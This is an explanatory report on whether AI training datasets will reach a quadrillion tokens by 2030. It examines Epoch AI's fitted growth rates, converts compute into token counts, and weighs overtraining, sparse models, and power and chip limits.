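# Projecting AI training datasets to 2030: the quadrillion-token trend line and the limits of data

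## What a quadrillion-token training run means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text. These datasets have grown by a factor of two to four every year since about 2010. In 2024 the largest held roughly 10 trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, about 0.8 of an English word. If the growth continued at the same rate, developers would train models on more than a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion, or 10^15) by 2030.

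The projection comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data*, a study from the research institute Epoch AI, reworked in 2024. They fitted a growth rate of 2.4 times a year to the training datasets of about 80 language models (a separate fit by Epoch AI gives 3.7) and wrote that "naively projecting" the trend from 10 trillion tokens suggested runs of over one quadrillion by the end of the decade. They added that such growth "cannot continue indefinitely", even with an unlimited supply of text. Datasets had grown because computing power had grown, and chips, electricity and money all limit computing power.

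In *Position*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) used the trend line to estimate demand for training data, not to forecast the size of future datasets. They averaged the line with a second curve, derived from projections of computing power, and asked when demand would catch up with the estimated supply of public text written by people. Their median answer was 2028, at around 400 trillion tokens, so in their model developers would run through the usable public text well before any dataset reached a quadrillion. Epoch AI's 2022 forerunner, *Will we run out of ML data*, had already called a plain projection of the trend "likely to be misleading", because an abnormally large rise in computing power had supported it. The revised study appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, the conference's category for papers that argue for a view.

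### Tokens, parameters and operations

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, most of them words or pieces of words. Different tokenizers cut in different places, but in practice this has little effect on token counts. Villalobos and colleagues ran three common tokenizers over the same thousand web pages and got averages of 621, 645 and 653 tokens a page. The kind of text matters more. GPT-4's tokenizer averages over four characters per token on an English web page, but only about two on modern Chinese poetry. Images and video can become tokens too, though how many tokens to count for them is a matter of judgment. Epoch AI assumes about 30 for one image or one second of video.

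A model itself consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. During training the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that really comes next, then shifts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. Each token costs about six arithmetic operations per parameter: two to compute the prediction, and four to work out the correction. One full pass through the training dataset is an epoch. Put together, these give the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute fills gaps in its database of models:

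training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens in the dataset × epochs

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Some models use only part of their network for each token, and only that part counts toward the total.

For example, Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, for a single pass over those tokens.

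Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A quadrillion tokens is two orders of magnitude more than 10 trillion. Growth by a factor of 2.4 a year is 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, since 10^0.38 is about 2.4, so the projection simply divides 2 by 0.38 to get a little over five years.

The compute needed for a quadrillion-token run depends on the size of the model. The classic result on compute-optimal training is that a fixed amount of compute produces the best model at about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a quadrillion tokens would train a model with 50 trillion parameters and require 3 × 10^29 FLOP. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion operations (10^27) for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained this year. The quadrillion-token run would take about 300 times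 as much compute.

Such a run could also take much less compute than that. Developers often overtrain, using more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, usually to get a smaller model that costs less to run. Llama 3 used 214 tokens per parameter, about eleven times the classic ratio. At Llama 3's ratio, a quadrillion tokens would train a model of under 5 trillion parameters and require about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 30 times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. A token count alone is therefore a weak guide to a model's size or capability.

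### The scale in words and books

A quadrillion tokens is about 800 trillion English words. In a sample of 301 books that Villalobos and colleagues examined, the average book had 587,000 characters, or around 140,000 tokens. At that length, a quadrillion tokens would fill seven billion books, nearly one for every person alive. Google estimated in 2010 that about 130 million different books existed. If all of them were of average length, they would contain about 18 trillion tokens, less than a fiftieth of a quadrillion.

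Paying people to write the rest would not be practical either. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At that rate, 800 trillion words would take more than eleven years.

### Three different counts of tokens

Headlines about trillions and quadrillions of tokens can refer to any of three quantities, and the projection concerns only one of them.

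Dataset size is the number of distinct tokens in a training dataset. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's figures, explains this with bird photographs. Someone who learns to identify birds from 100 different photos has a training dataset of 100, however often they review them. The quadrillion-token trend line projects this count forward.

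Real datasets fit the definition only loosely because the web contains many copies of the same text. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) points to FineWeb, a public collection of 15 trillion tokens of filtered English web text. Its makers deliberately left many duplicates in because they found that removing all of them made models worse. A single pass through FineWeb therefore repeats popular passages several times, and the dataset contains fewer than 15 trillion distinct tokens.

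Tokens seen is the number of tokens a model processes during training, including repeats. A model trained for four epochs on 250 trillion distinct tokens would process a quadrillion, and its developer could fairly call that a quadrillion-token run. But the run would need only a quarter as much text as the trend line implies for 2030. Villalobos and colleagues give one to four epochs as typical. The compute required depends on tokens seen, because processing a passage takes as much work the fourth time as the first.

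The last count is the number of tokens that a company's models process in use, as they read requests and write replies. It does not measure the size of a training dataset. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, put Google's figure at over 3.2 quadrillion a month. At that rate, Google's models process a quadrillion tokens in less than ten days, but this does not show that anyone has trained on a quadrillion. Much of this traffic is text that a model has just written or material that it reads again for each new request, and the total can rise as long as there are customers and chips to serve them.

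The supply of human-written text directly limits only the first of these counts, dataset size. A developer can raise tokens seen by training for another epoch, and tokens served by adding a data center. Developers can also get around the limit on dataset size with synthetic data, which is text that AI models write or rewrite for use in training. In May 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said it would be "very strange" if the best way to train a model were to generate "a quadrillion tokens of synthetic data" and feed it back in, as O'Brien (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*. His objection was that this would be inefficient.

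### Stock and flow

A stock is the amount of something that exists at a given time, and a flow is the amount people add each year. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text to the internet in 2024, many times the size of that year's largest training dataset. But this flow was only between 6 and 16 percent of the stock of text already on the web from earlier years.

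The stock of public web pages indexed by search engines, which developers can easily collect, probably grows more slowly still. Between 2 and 16 percent of web links break in a typical year, and some of the text behind them disappears for good. The number of internet users rises by only a few percent a year, and the average user does not seem to be writing much more. Tweets per user, for instance, stayed roughly constant. From this evidence, Villalobos and colleagues estimated growth of between 0 and 10 percent a year.

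The effective stock is the amount of that text left after developers discard the low-quality part, adjusted upward because models can usefully train on some text more than once. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024 was about 300 trillion tokens. The table below starts from that figure and a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, with the stock growing by 5 percent a year and the dataset by a factor of 2.4 a year.

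| Year | Dataset size (trillion tokens) | Effective stock (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 300 |
| 2025 | 24 | 315 |
| 2026 | 58 | 331 |
| 2027 | 138 | 347 |
| 2028 | 332 | 365 |
| 2029 | 796 | 383 |
| 2030 | 1,911 | 402 |

In 2026, the dataset on the trend line is less than a fifth of the effective stock, and supply looks ample. By 2028 it is nine-tenths of the stock. The crossing date, when dataset size equals the effective stock, comes soon after, and by 2030 the projected dataset is almost five times the stock. The change is abrupt because a dataset that grows 2.4 times a year adds 1.4 times its previous size each year.

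By the same arithmetic, the crossing date depends little on the stock of data. If the stock grew by 10 percent a year instead of 5, the crossing would come about three months later. If the stock were ten times as large, it would come less than three years later. The growth rate of the datasets matters far more, and the table assumes that this rate will continue.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of the study's authors, compared the process to a "literal gold rush" that depletes a finite resource, as O'Brien reported. The comparison fits the race to secure supplies, but training does not use text up, so a developer can train the next model on everything the last one was trained on. Good text that the last model was not trained on becomes scarce, and a shortage of it would stop datasets from growing but would not shrink them.

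Whether anyone will train on a quadrillion distinct tokens by 2030 therefore depends on several questions, each with different evidence. Fitted trends show how fast datasets have grown so far and how precisely that rate is known. Estimates of how many tokens developers could process have to start from chips, power and budgets. Counts of existing text, images and video indicate how much data is available, while training experiments test how far repetition, filtering and synthetic data can extend that supply. Developers' disclosures up to 2026 can help check whether datasets have stayed on the trend line since 2024. The long record of predictions that coal, oil or web text would run out shows how forecasts of this type tend to fail.

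## Trend lines fitted to past dataset sizes

The growth rate of 2.4 times a year behind the quadrillion-token projection comes from a regression, which finds the straight line that best fits a set of points. Each point represents a language model, plotted by its publication date and the size of its training dataset. The result depends heavily on which models are included. Researchers using the same database have published growth rates that imply anywhere from 0.25 to 26 quadrillion tokens in 2030.

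### Fitting the line

Villalobos and colleagues took about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 from the hand-picked database kept by their institute, Epoch AI. Epoch AI currently marks a model as notable if its paper has more than 5,000 citations, if over a million people use it each month, if it achieved the best result on a recognized benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), or if its training was expensive enough. Staff can add other models at their discretion.

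The next step is to replace each dataset size with its logarithm. In the table that Epoch AI now publishes, sizes run from 6,200 words, for an academic model of 2014, to 150 trillion. On an ordinary chart, almost every model from before 2023 would lie flat along the bottom. On a logarithmic scale, 10 million becomes 7 and 10 trillion becomes 13, and growth by the same factor every year becomes a straight line:

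log10(dataset size) = a + b × year

The regression finds the values of a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope, b, is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year, which Villalobos and colleagues found to be 0.38.

They then used a bootstrap to estimate how precise this slope is. A program draws 80 models at random from the list of 80, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. It fits a line to the new list, records the slope, and repeats this many times. The middle 95 percent of the slopes ran from 0.27 to 0.48. This interval reflects how much the slope depends on which models are on the list, but it does not account for any bias in how people choose them.

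Villalobos and colleagues started the projection at 10 trillion tokens in 2024, a round figure a little below the largest datasets that developers had reported by then (12 trillion for Databricks' DBRX and 15 trillion for Llama 3). The regression leaves out GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra because OpenAI and Google had not reported their dataset sizes. As a check, the researchers estimated that those models would have needed around 13 trillion tokens, assuming about 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute and 20 tokens per parameter. This is in line with the other figures.

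Carrying the trend forward for six years means multiplying the starting value by 10^(6 × slope):

| Slope (OOM a year) | Growth over six years | Dataset size in 2030 | Year the line reaches a quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (low end) | 10^1.62, or 42 times | 0.4 quadrillion | 2031 |
| 0.38 (central) | 10^2.28, or 190 times | 1.9 quadrillion | 2029 |
| 0.48 (high end) | 10^2.88, or 760 times | 7.6 quadrillion | 2028 |

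The high end is 18 times the low end because an error in the slope compounds every year. The starting value matters much less. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would raise every figure by half and bring the central line to a quadrillion about six months sooner.

### Other published rates

The 2.4 figure is one of at least five published growth rates. In the original 2022 version of their study, Villalobos and colleagues gave a doubling time of 15.8 months for language datasets, or growth of 1.7 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecast commissioned by Google DeepMind, gives growth of 2.7 times a year. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, gives a doubling time of about eight months. The highest rate, 3.7 times a year, is on Epoch AI's current data page.

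From the same start of 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they give these totals:

| Source of the rate | Growth a year | OOM a year | Growth over six years | Dataset size in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 version | 1.7 times | 0.23 | 24 times | 0.24 quadrillion |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 version | 2.4 times | 0.38 | 190 times | 1.9 quadrillion |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | 2.7 times | 0.43 | 2.7^6, or 387 times | 3.9 quadrillion |
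| Stanford HAI | 2.8 times | 0.45 | nine doublings, or 512 times | 5.1 quadrillion |
| Epoch AI, current data page | 3.7 times | 0.57 | 3.7^6, or 2,566 times | 26 quadrillion |

The projection is long enough that rounding the 2022 rate from 0.23 to 0.2 orders of magnitude lowers the total from 0.24 to 0.16 quadrillion tokens.

All five rates come from Epoch AI's data (Stanford HAI credits Epoch AI for its figure), so they are not independent checks on one another. They still differ by more than the published error range. The current rate of 0.57 is well above the 2024 interval of 0.27 to 0.48, and the 2022 rate is below it. The bootstrap therefore leaves out a large part of the uncertainty, which comes from how people compiled the list.

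### Why the rates differ

One reason is that the sample behind the 2022 rate went back to 1990, while the 2024 sample starts in 2010. Growth has not been steady within the later period either. Stanford HAI gives about 2 billion tokens for the original Transformer of 2017 (the design that nearly all current language models use), 374 billion for GPT-3 in 2020 and 15 trillion for Llama 3.3 in 2024. Dataset size therefore grew nearly sixfold a year between the Transformer and GPT-3, and about 2.3-fold a year between GPT-3 and Llama 3.3. A regression over the whole period would average the faster and slower growth.

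The mix of models has changed even more than the period. In much language research of the 2010s, university groups and company labs competed on a few academic benchmarks, each with its own small training set. The Penn Treebank has about 930,000 words, and WikiText-2 has 2 million. A new record on either could make a model notable. In Epoch AI's table, 21 of the 77 models from 2015 to 2020 have a dataset size that exactly matches one of these two. In 2017, 11 of the 16 models had datasets of under 10 million words.

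These models then disappear from the table. After 2020 it includes only one model with fewer than 10 million data points, a program for writing code that Microsoft published in 2023. By 2024 the smallest dataset in the table has 1.5 trillion tokens. The minimum rose because researchers moved on to general-purpose models and the small training sets dropped out of the sample, not because datasets like the Penn Treebank grew.

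The effect on the apparent growth rate is very large:

| | 2017 | 2024 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median dataset in the table | 2 million | 7.6 trillion | 8.7 times |
| Largest dataset in the table | 130 billion | 18 trillion | 2.0 times |

The median dataset size grew by a factor of 3.8 million in seven years, while the largest grew by a factor of about 140. A regression on all notable models combines the two trends, so part of its slope comes from small models dropping off the list. That part cannot continue, because no small models remain on the list. This is a good reason to distrust the highest rate, 3.7 times a year, as a guide to 2030, even if it correctly describes the average notable model since 2010.

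Epoch AI's rules for inclusion have the same effect. A model can qualify on training cost if it cost more than $1 million or 1 percent of the most expensive run to date, whichever is greater, so the threshold rises as the leading developers spend more. When a developer has released several sizes of a model, Epoch AI prefers to include the one that used the most computing power. The database also has far fewer models from early years. In June 2026 it held 1,801 language models developed since 2018 and only 131 deep-learning language models from 2010 to 2018, so a few dozen papers can determine where the trend line starts.

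The projection also takes its slope from notable models in general but its starting value, 10 trillion tokens, from the largest datasets of 2024. This is harmless only if the gap between typical and largest models stays constant, but it shrank from a factor of 65,000 in 2017 to about two in 2024. A more relevant group for forecasting the largest future run would be what Epoch AI calls frontier models, those in the top ten by training compute when they came out.

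OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive recent models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Those datasets are probably among the largest, so a trend line fitted without them could understate recent growth. In June 2024, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, a dashboard of headline figures, still had an entry for the size of language training datasets. Its successor, *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, gives growth rates for training compute and chips but not for dataset size.

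### The slope among large models

Comparing only large models avoids the problem of small academic datasets. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-3, published in May 2020, at 370 billion tokens and Alibaba's Qwen3, published in April 2025, at 36 trillion. That is growth by a factor of 97 in 4.9 years, or 0.40 orders of magnitude (about 2.5 times) a year. From 10 trillion tokens in 2024, this rate gives 2.7 quadrillion in 2030. The rate is close to the central rate of the 2024 regression, which suggests that the regression describes large models since 2020 fairly well, despite the flaws in its sample.

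A line through two points depends entirely on the points, though, and other choices are just as defensible:

| From | To | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec (2013), 33 billion | Qwen3 (2025), 36 trillion | 1.8 times |
| Google's translation system GNMT (2016), 390 billion | Qwen3 (2025), 36 trillion | 1.7 times |
| GPT-3 (2020), 370 billion | Qwen3 (2025), 36 trillion | 2.5 times |
| GPT-3 (2020), 370 billion | gpt-oss-120b (2025), 150 trillion | 3.2 times |

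According to the table, Google trained GNMT on slightly more text in 2016 than OpenAI used for GPT-3 almost four years later. Measured from GNMT, dataset growth has been no faster than the 2022 study estimated. Including gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, raises the projected total for 2030 from 2.7 to about 10 quadrillion tokens. Most forecasters would treat its dataset size as an outlier, because it is more than four times that of any other model in the table, and OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b, released the same day, is listed at only 23 trillion tokens.

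A smaller problem is that Epoch AI's table seems to list some datasets in words and others in tokens. It has 9 trillion data points for DBRX, while Villalobos and colleagues give 12 trillion tokens, which is 9 trillion words at 0.75 words per token. Both sources have 15 trillion for Llama 3. If the GPT-3 figure is in words and the Qwen3 figure is in tokens, converting them to the same unit lowers the growth between them from 2.5 to 2.4 times a year. The choice of unit would not affect the slope if it were consistent, because multiplying every dataset by the same number moves the line up or down without tilting it.

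Mixing text with other kinds of data can distort a trend line more. The table also includes CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, at 400 million image-caption pairs. Comparing that number with GPT-3's 370 billion means very little. Our World in Data warns that such counts are comparable only within a single domain, such as text or images.

### The case for extrapolation

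These problems affect the choice of a growth rate, but they do not show that extrapolating a trend is the wrong way to forecast. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* defends the practice at length. As a baseline, it recommends looking at a quantity's recent growth, investigating the causes, and assuming the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason it should not. A forecaster who expects a break has to explain what will cause it. Feeling that the number is absurdly large is not enough, because such feelings have often been wrong in AI.

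The main evidence is the history of training compute. According to Epoch AI, compute has grown by about four times a year since 2010, and a forecaster who extrapolated the trend in 2020 could have predicted the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. That period included the spread of the Transformer and the arrival of commercial chatbots. On this argument, a trend that continued through such large changes should also continue through most of the surprises of the next few years. Epoch AI also has a reason to expect exponential growth in particular, since investment often grows in proportion to its current size when returns pay for further investment.

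The argument for extrapolating past growth is strong for compute but weaker for datasets, partly because dataset extrapolations have a worse record. The 2022 study put the largest language datasets at 2 trillion words in October of that year. At the study's own growth rate of 1.7 times a year, the largest dataset in April 2024 would have been about 4.4 trillion words, or about 6 trillion at the top of its error range. Llama 3, released that month, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or around 12 trillion words, so the extrapolation was too low by almost a factor of three after only eighteen months. An underestimate doesn't support the view that a quadrillion tokens is too high, but it does show that the fitted line is a poor guide to the size of the largest training run's dataset.

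The argument about proportional growth also applies less directly to datasets. Having a large dataset does not make it easier to collect a larger one, since the first already contains the text that was easiest to find. If datasets have grown exponentially, something else must have driven that growth, such as revenue or computing power.

After examining the causes of the trend, Epoch AI does not simply extend the rate of 2.7 times a year to 2030. It warns that "further dataset growth could change significantly" as good human-written text becomes scarce. It also expects the growth of human-made data to slow as developers put more compute into training models to reason, which needs less of that data. Villalobos and colleagues gave the historical projection only half the weight in their forecast of demand because it "seems to contradict reasonable assumptions about compute scaling".

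### Causes that the regression leaves out

The fitted equation's only explanatory variable is the date, but datasets grow because developers decide to use more data. The slope combines all their reasons into a single number. Some of those reasons may last until 2030, while others were changes that could happen only once.

Datasets jumped in size when developers moved to general-purpose training. Early language models learned from collections of text that suited one task, such as summarizing articles or answering questions. Epoch AI dates the lasting change to OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018. After that, developers began to train on as much of the web as they could use, a jump that a developer who already collects text from the whole web cannot repeat.

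Another one-time change came when developers began training models on more data relative to their size. DeepMind trained Gopher, published in December 2021, on 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, published less than four months later, on 1.4 trillion. The dataset grew almost fivefold while training compute fell slightly, from 6.3 × 10^23 to 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepMind's researchers had concluded that developers were making their models too large for the amount of data they used, and they trained Chinchilla to test a better balance. Other developers followed. In a regression, this correction looks the same as steady growth, so extrapolating it to 2030 amounts to assuming that a similar correction will happen every few years.

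A long trend can also break upward, and image datasets may be an example. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues found that image datasets had doubled only every 41.5 months, but a few recent models had used far more images than the trend implied, up to 3 billion. They could not tell whether these models were exceptions or the start of faster growth. Fitting a line doesn't help, because the first points of a new trend look the same as a few outliers until more models are released.

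The equation also has no term for the supply of text, so the line continues past the stock of usable text at the same growth rate and reaches a quintillion (10^18) tokens by 2037. That would be about 900 books of average length for every person now alive. Nobody has proposed this as a forecast, but it comes from the same extrapolation as the figure for 2030. Any reason to stop the line at a particular date has to come from outside the regression, beginning with the growth of computing power.

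## Projections from computing power and its physical limits

A forecaster can start from training compute and calculate how much data a developer with that much compute would want, instead of fitting a line through past datasets. Villalobos and colleagues drew the second of their two demand curves this way. The method offers a reason for dataset growth, and anyone can check its projections against measurable quantities such as chips, electric power and spending.

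### From compute to tokens

For one pass over the data, training compute C equals 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. With C fixed, a developer who wants a larger model has to train it on less text. At the classic ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, which leaves an equation with only compute and data in it:

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = (6/20) × D²

D = √((20/6) × C)

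A training run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly the reported scale of GPT-6 Astra, needs about 58 trillion tokens by this formula. The trend line that starts from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 also reaches about that figure in 2026.

Training data should grow with the square root of compute, so a developer with four times the compute should double both the model's size and its data. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. That implies data growth of 2.2 times a year, with a range of 2.0 to 2.4. The central trend of 2.4 times a year is therefore at the top of the range that compute growth can explain if tokens per parameter stay constant.

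Villalobos and colleagues took future values of training compute, C, from a 2022 projection of the largest training runs. The projection has a wide uncertainty range, at the top of which spending on compute reaches 1 percent of gross world product. The resulting curve for data stays close to the historical trend until about 2030, then flattens as limits on chips, power and money slow the growth of compute.

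D is the number of tokens seen in training, counting repeats, so a run of several epochs needs fewer distinct tokens. C covers only the compute used to learn from the dataset, which is less than a developer's whole training budget. Developers now use part of that budget for reasoning training, in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers and learns from its own attempts. For DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, Epoch AI cites an estimate that tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems led to trillions of tokens of generated text. If half of a run's compute went to this kind of training, the formula's D would fall by 29 percent.

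### Data growth that outpaces compute

The faster published growth rates for training data are harder to reconcile with growth in compute. With r as the number of tokens per parameter, the formula for data (D) in terms of compute (C) becomes D = √(r × C / 6). The square of the growth in data then equals the growth in r times the growth in compute. The table shows what several rates of data growth would require if compute grows fivefold each year and r was 20 in 2024.

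| Growth in data a year | Growth in tokens per parameter a year | Growth in model size a year | Tokens per parameter in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | none | 2.2 times | 20 |
| 2.4 times | 1.15 times | 2.1 times | 47 |
| 2.7 times | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 190 |
| 3.7 times | 2.7 times | 1.4 times | 8,400 |

The ratio of training tokens to parameters has risen this fast before, from 20 for Chinchilla in 2022 to 214 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. But the increase depends on which models are compared. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, released two months after Llama 3, has 26 tokens per parameter, almost no increase over Chinchilla, and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released the same month as Nemotron, has 96.

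Most of this spread comes from how developers intend to use each model. Meta overtrained the smallest Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, by close to 100 times, or about 2,000 tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues note that developers overtrain their largest models much less because of the expense. At a growth rate of 3.7 times a year, the largest run of 2030 would use four times as many tokens per parameter as that small Llama. This is a strong reason not to apply that rate to the largest runs, even if text were unlimited.

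### Overtraining and sparse models

Developers overtrain models because they pay to run them as well as to train them. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model. With enough use, a smaller model trained on more text costs less over its lifetime than a larger one of the same quality.

The case for this is easy to see at Google's volume. Training a model on a quadrillion tokens takes as much compute as running it on three quadrillion tokens, and Google's models together process slightly more than that each month. Google spreads this traffic over models of many sizes, so the comparison is loose. Still, for a model with traffic on that scale, the compute saved on each token could soon offset the extra compute of a much longer training run.

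Overtraining by a factor of 5 means using 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20. For the same compute, the model has 1/√5 as many parameters and trains on √5, or about 2.2, times as much data. Villalobos and colleagues consider this degree of overtraining a reasonable guess at what developers will choose. Since 2.2 times is about one year's growth in dataset size, their crossing date comes a year earlier, and the largest run at that point would use around 6 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^28.

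A model's design can further increase the amount of data it needs. The figure of 20 comes from dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers are made up of many small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have a huge number of parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each token. For these models, N in the formula is the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token.

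Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worked out what this could mean for data. He started from 40 tokens per parameter, which Meta had measured as the best ratio for its own dataset when it developed the largest Llama 3 model. He then cited a paper from January 2025 on how the best ratio changes with sparsity. If one parameter in eight is active, the best run uses about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model would, and if one in 32 is active, about six times as many. Six times 40 is 240. For a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which he thought developers might manage in 2028 or 2029, the formula gives:

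D = √(240 × 5 × 10^28 / 6) = 1.4 × 10^15, or 1,400 trillion tokens

This is the clearest published argument that a developer would want more than a quadrillion tokens before 2030, but each step is uncertain. The ratios come from runs at least a thousand times smaller than the one Nesov applied them to. The rise from 20 to 40 rests on two measurements with different datasets, and Nesov only says that 240 "might well turn out to be optimal". The model would also need about 6 trillion active parameters and, if one in 32 parameters were active, around 190 trillion in total. A developer who couldn't find enough text could choose a less sparse model and accept a somewhat worse result for the same compute. For a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, Nesov's figures fall from 400 trillion tokens at one in 32 to 280 trillion at one in eight.

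The choice of ratio has a large effect on the compute needed for a quadrillion tokens:

| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^27 FLOP | Years of growth at 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (classic ratio) | 50 trillion | 3 × 10^29 | 300 | 3.5 |
| 40 (Meta's measurement) | 25 trillion | 1.5 × 10^29 | 150 | 3.1 |
| 100 (overtrained by 5) | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^28 | 60 | 2.5 |
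| 240 (Nesov's sparse model) | 4 trillion | 2.5 × 10^28 | 25 | 2.0 |

If compute keeps growing fivefold each year from the level used for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, a developer would have enough to train the sparse model in 2028 and the dense one in 2030.

### Power

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether the physical inputs to training could support fourfold annual growth in computing power until the end of the decade. It estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow in 2030. The last column below gives the number of tokens for each run, calculated with the formula.

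| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Tokens at 20 per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 180 trillion to 1 quadrillion |
| Power across several sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 260 trillion to 2.6 quadrillion |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 580 trillion to 4.1 quadrillion |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 3 to 18 quadrillion |

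Taking these limits together, Epoch AI judged a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP feasible by 2030. At the classic ratio of tokens to parameters, such a run would process about 820 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. It started from the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on a cluster that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030. It also assumed that developers would double efficiency again by calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, and that runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or 6 gigawatts. A large nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, next to one of Amazon's data center campuses, produces 2.5 gigawatts.

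The assumption that training runs would get longer has held up badly. *AI in 2030*, which Epoch AI published a year later, cited reports that frontier training runs had settled at around two months. It estimated that the largest run of 2030 would use about 10^29 FLOP, half the earlier figure, and need about 10 gigawatts of power. The 2024 calculation gives a similar result without the threefold increase in run length, about 8 gigawatts for 10^29 FLOP. On the same basis, a quadrillion-token run would need around 25 gigawatts at 20 tokens per parameter and about 2 gigawatts at Nesov's ratio of 240.

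A two-gigawatt training run could soon be feasible. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total capacity of OpenAI's data centers at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, triple that of a year earlier, and cites an internal company forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. A 25-gigawatt run would probably need more than OpenAI's entire forecast capacity for 2027.

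The largest data centers also allow a direct estimate of training compute. Epoch AI currently lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data center, with computing power equal to that of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If a run lasted 3.5 months and used 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, as Nesov assumes, Colossus 2 could supply about 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would supply 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP on the same assumptions. That would be enough to train on about 210 trillion tokens at the classic ratio, or 740 trillion at 240 tokens per active parameter.

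Known plans imply slower growth than in recent years. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest site doubled every seven months between August 2024 and mid-2026, but the planned rise from 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028 is a doubling every eleven months. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so an unexpected larger site is unlikely before 2028. Extending both rates from Hyperion to mid-2030 gives a training run of between 9 × 10^28 and 2.7 × 10^29 FLOP, close to the range of Epoch AI's two forecasts. Even the slower rate implies 24 million H100-equivalents, which would need about 14 gigawatts at New Carlisle's power per chip, adjusted for four more years of efficiency gains. No planned campus has nearly that much power, so developers would have to spread such a run over several sites.

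### Chips

The next constraint in the 2024 estimate was chip production. The shortages were in high-bandwidth memory and in advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit. Silicon wafers were less of a constraint, since data center chips used only a small part of the leading factories' output. Epoch AI expected the number of chips to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year and the speed of each chip by 44 percent. Together, these rates imply that computing power would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year.

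Production has since been in the upper half of this range. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for a new generation of chips.

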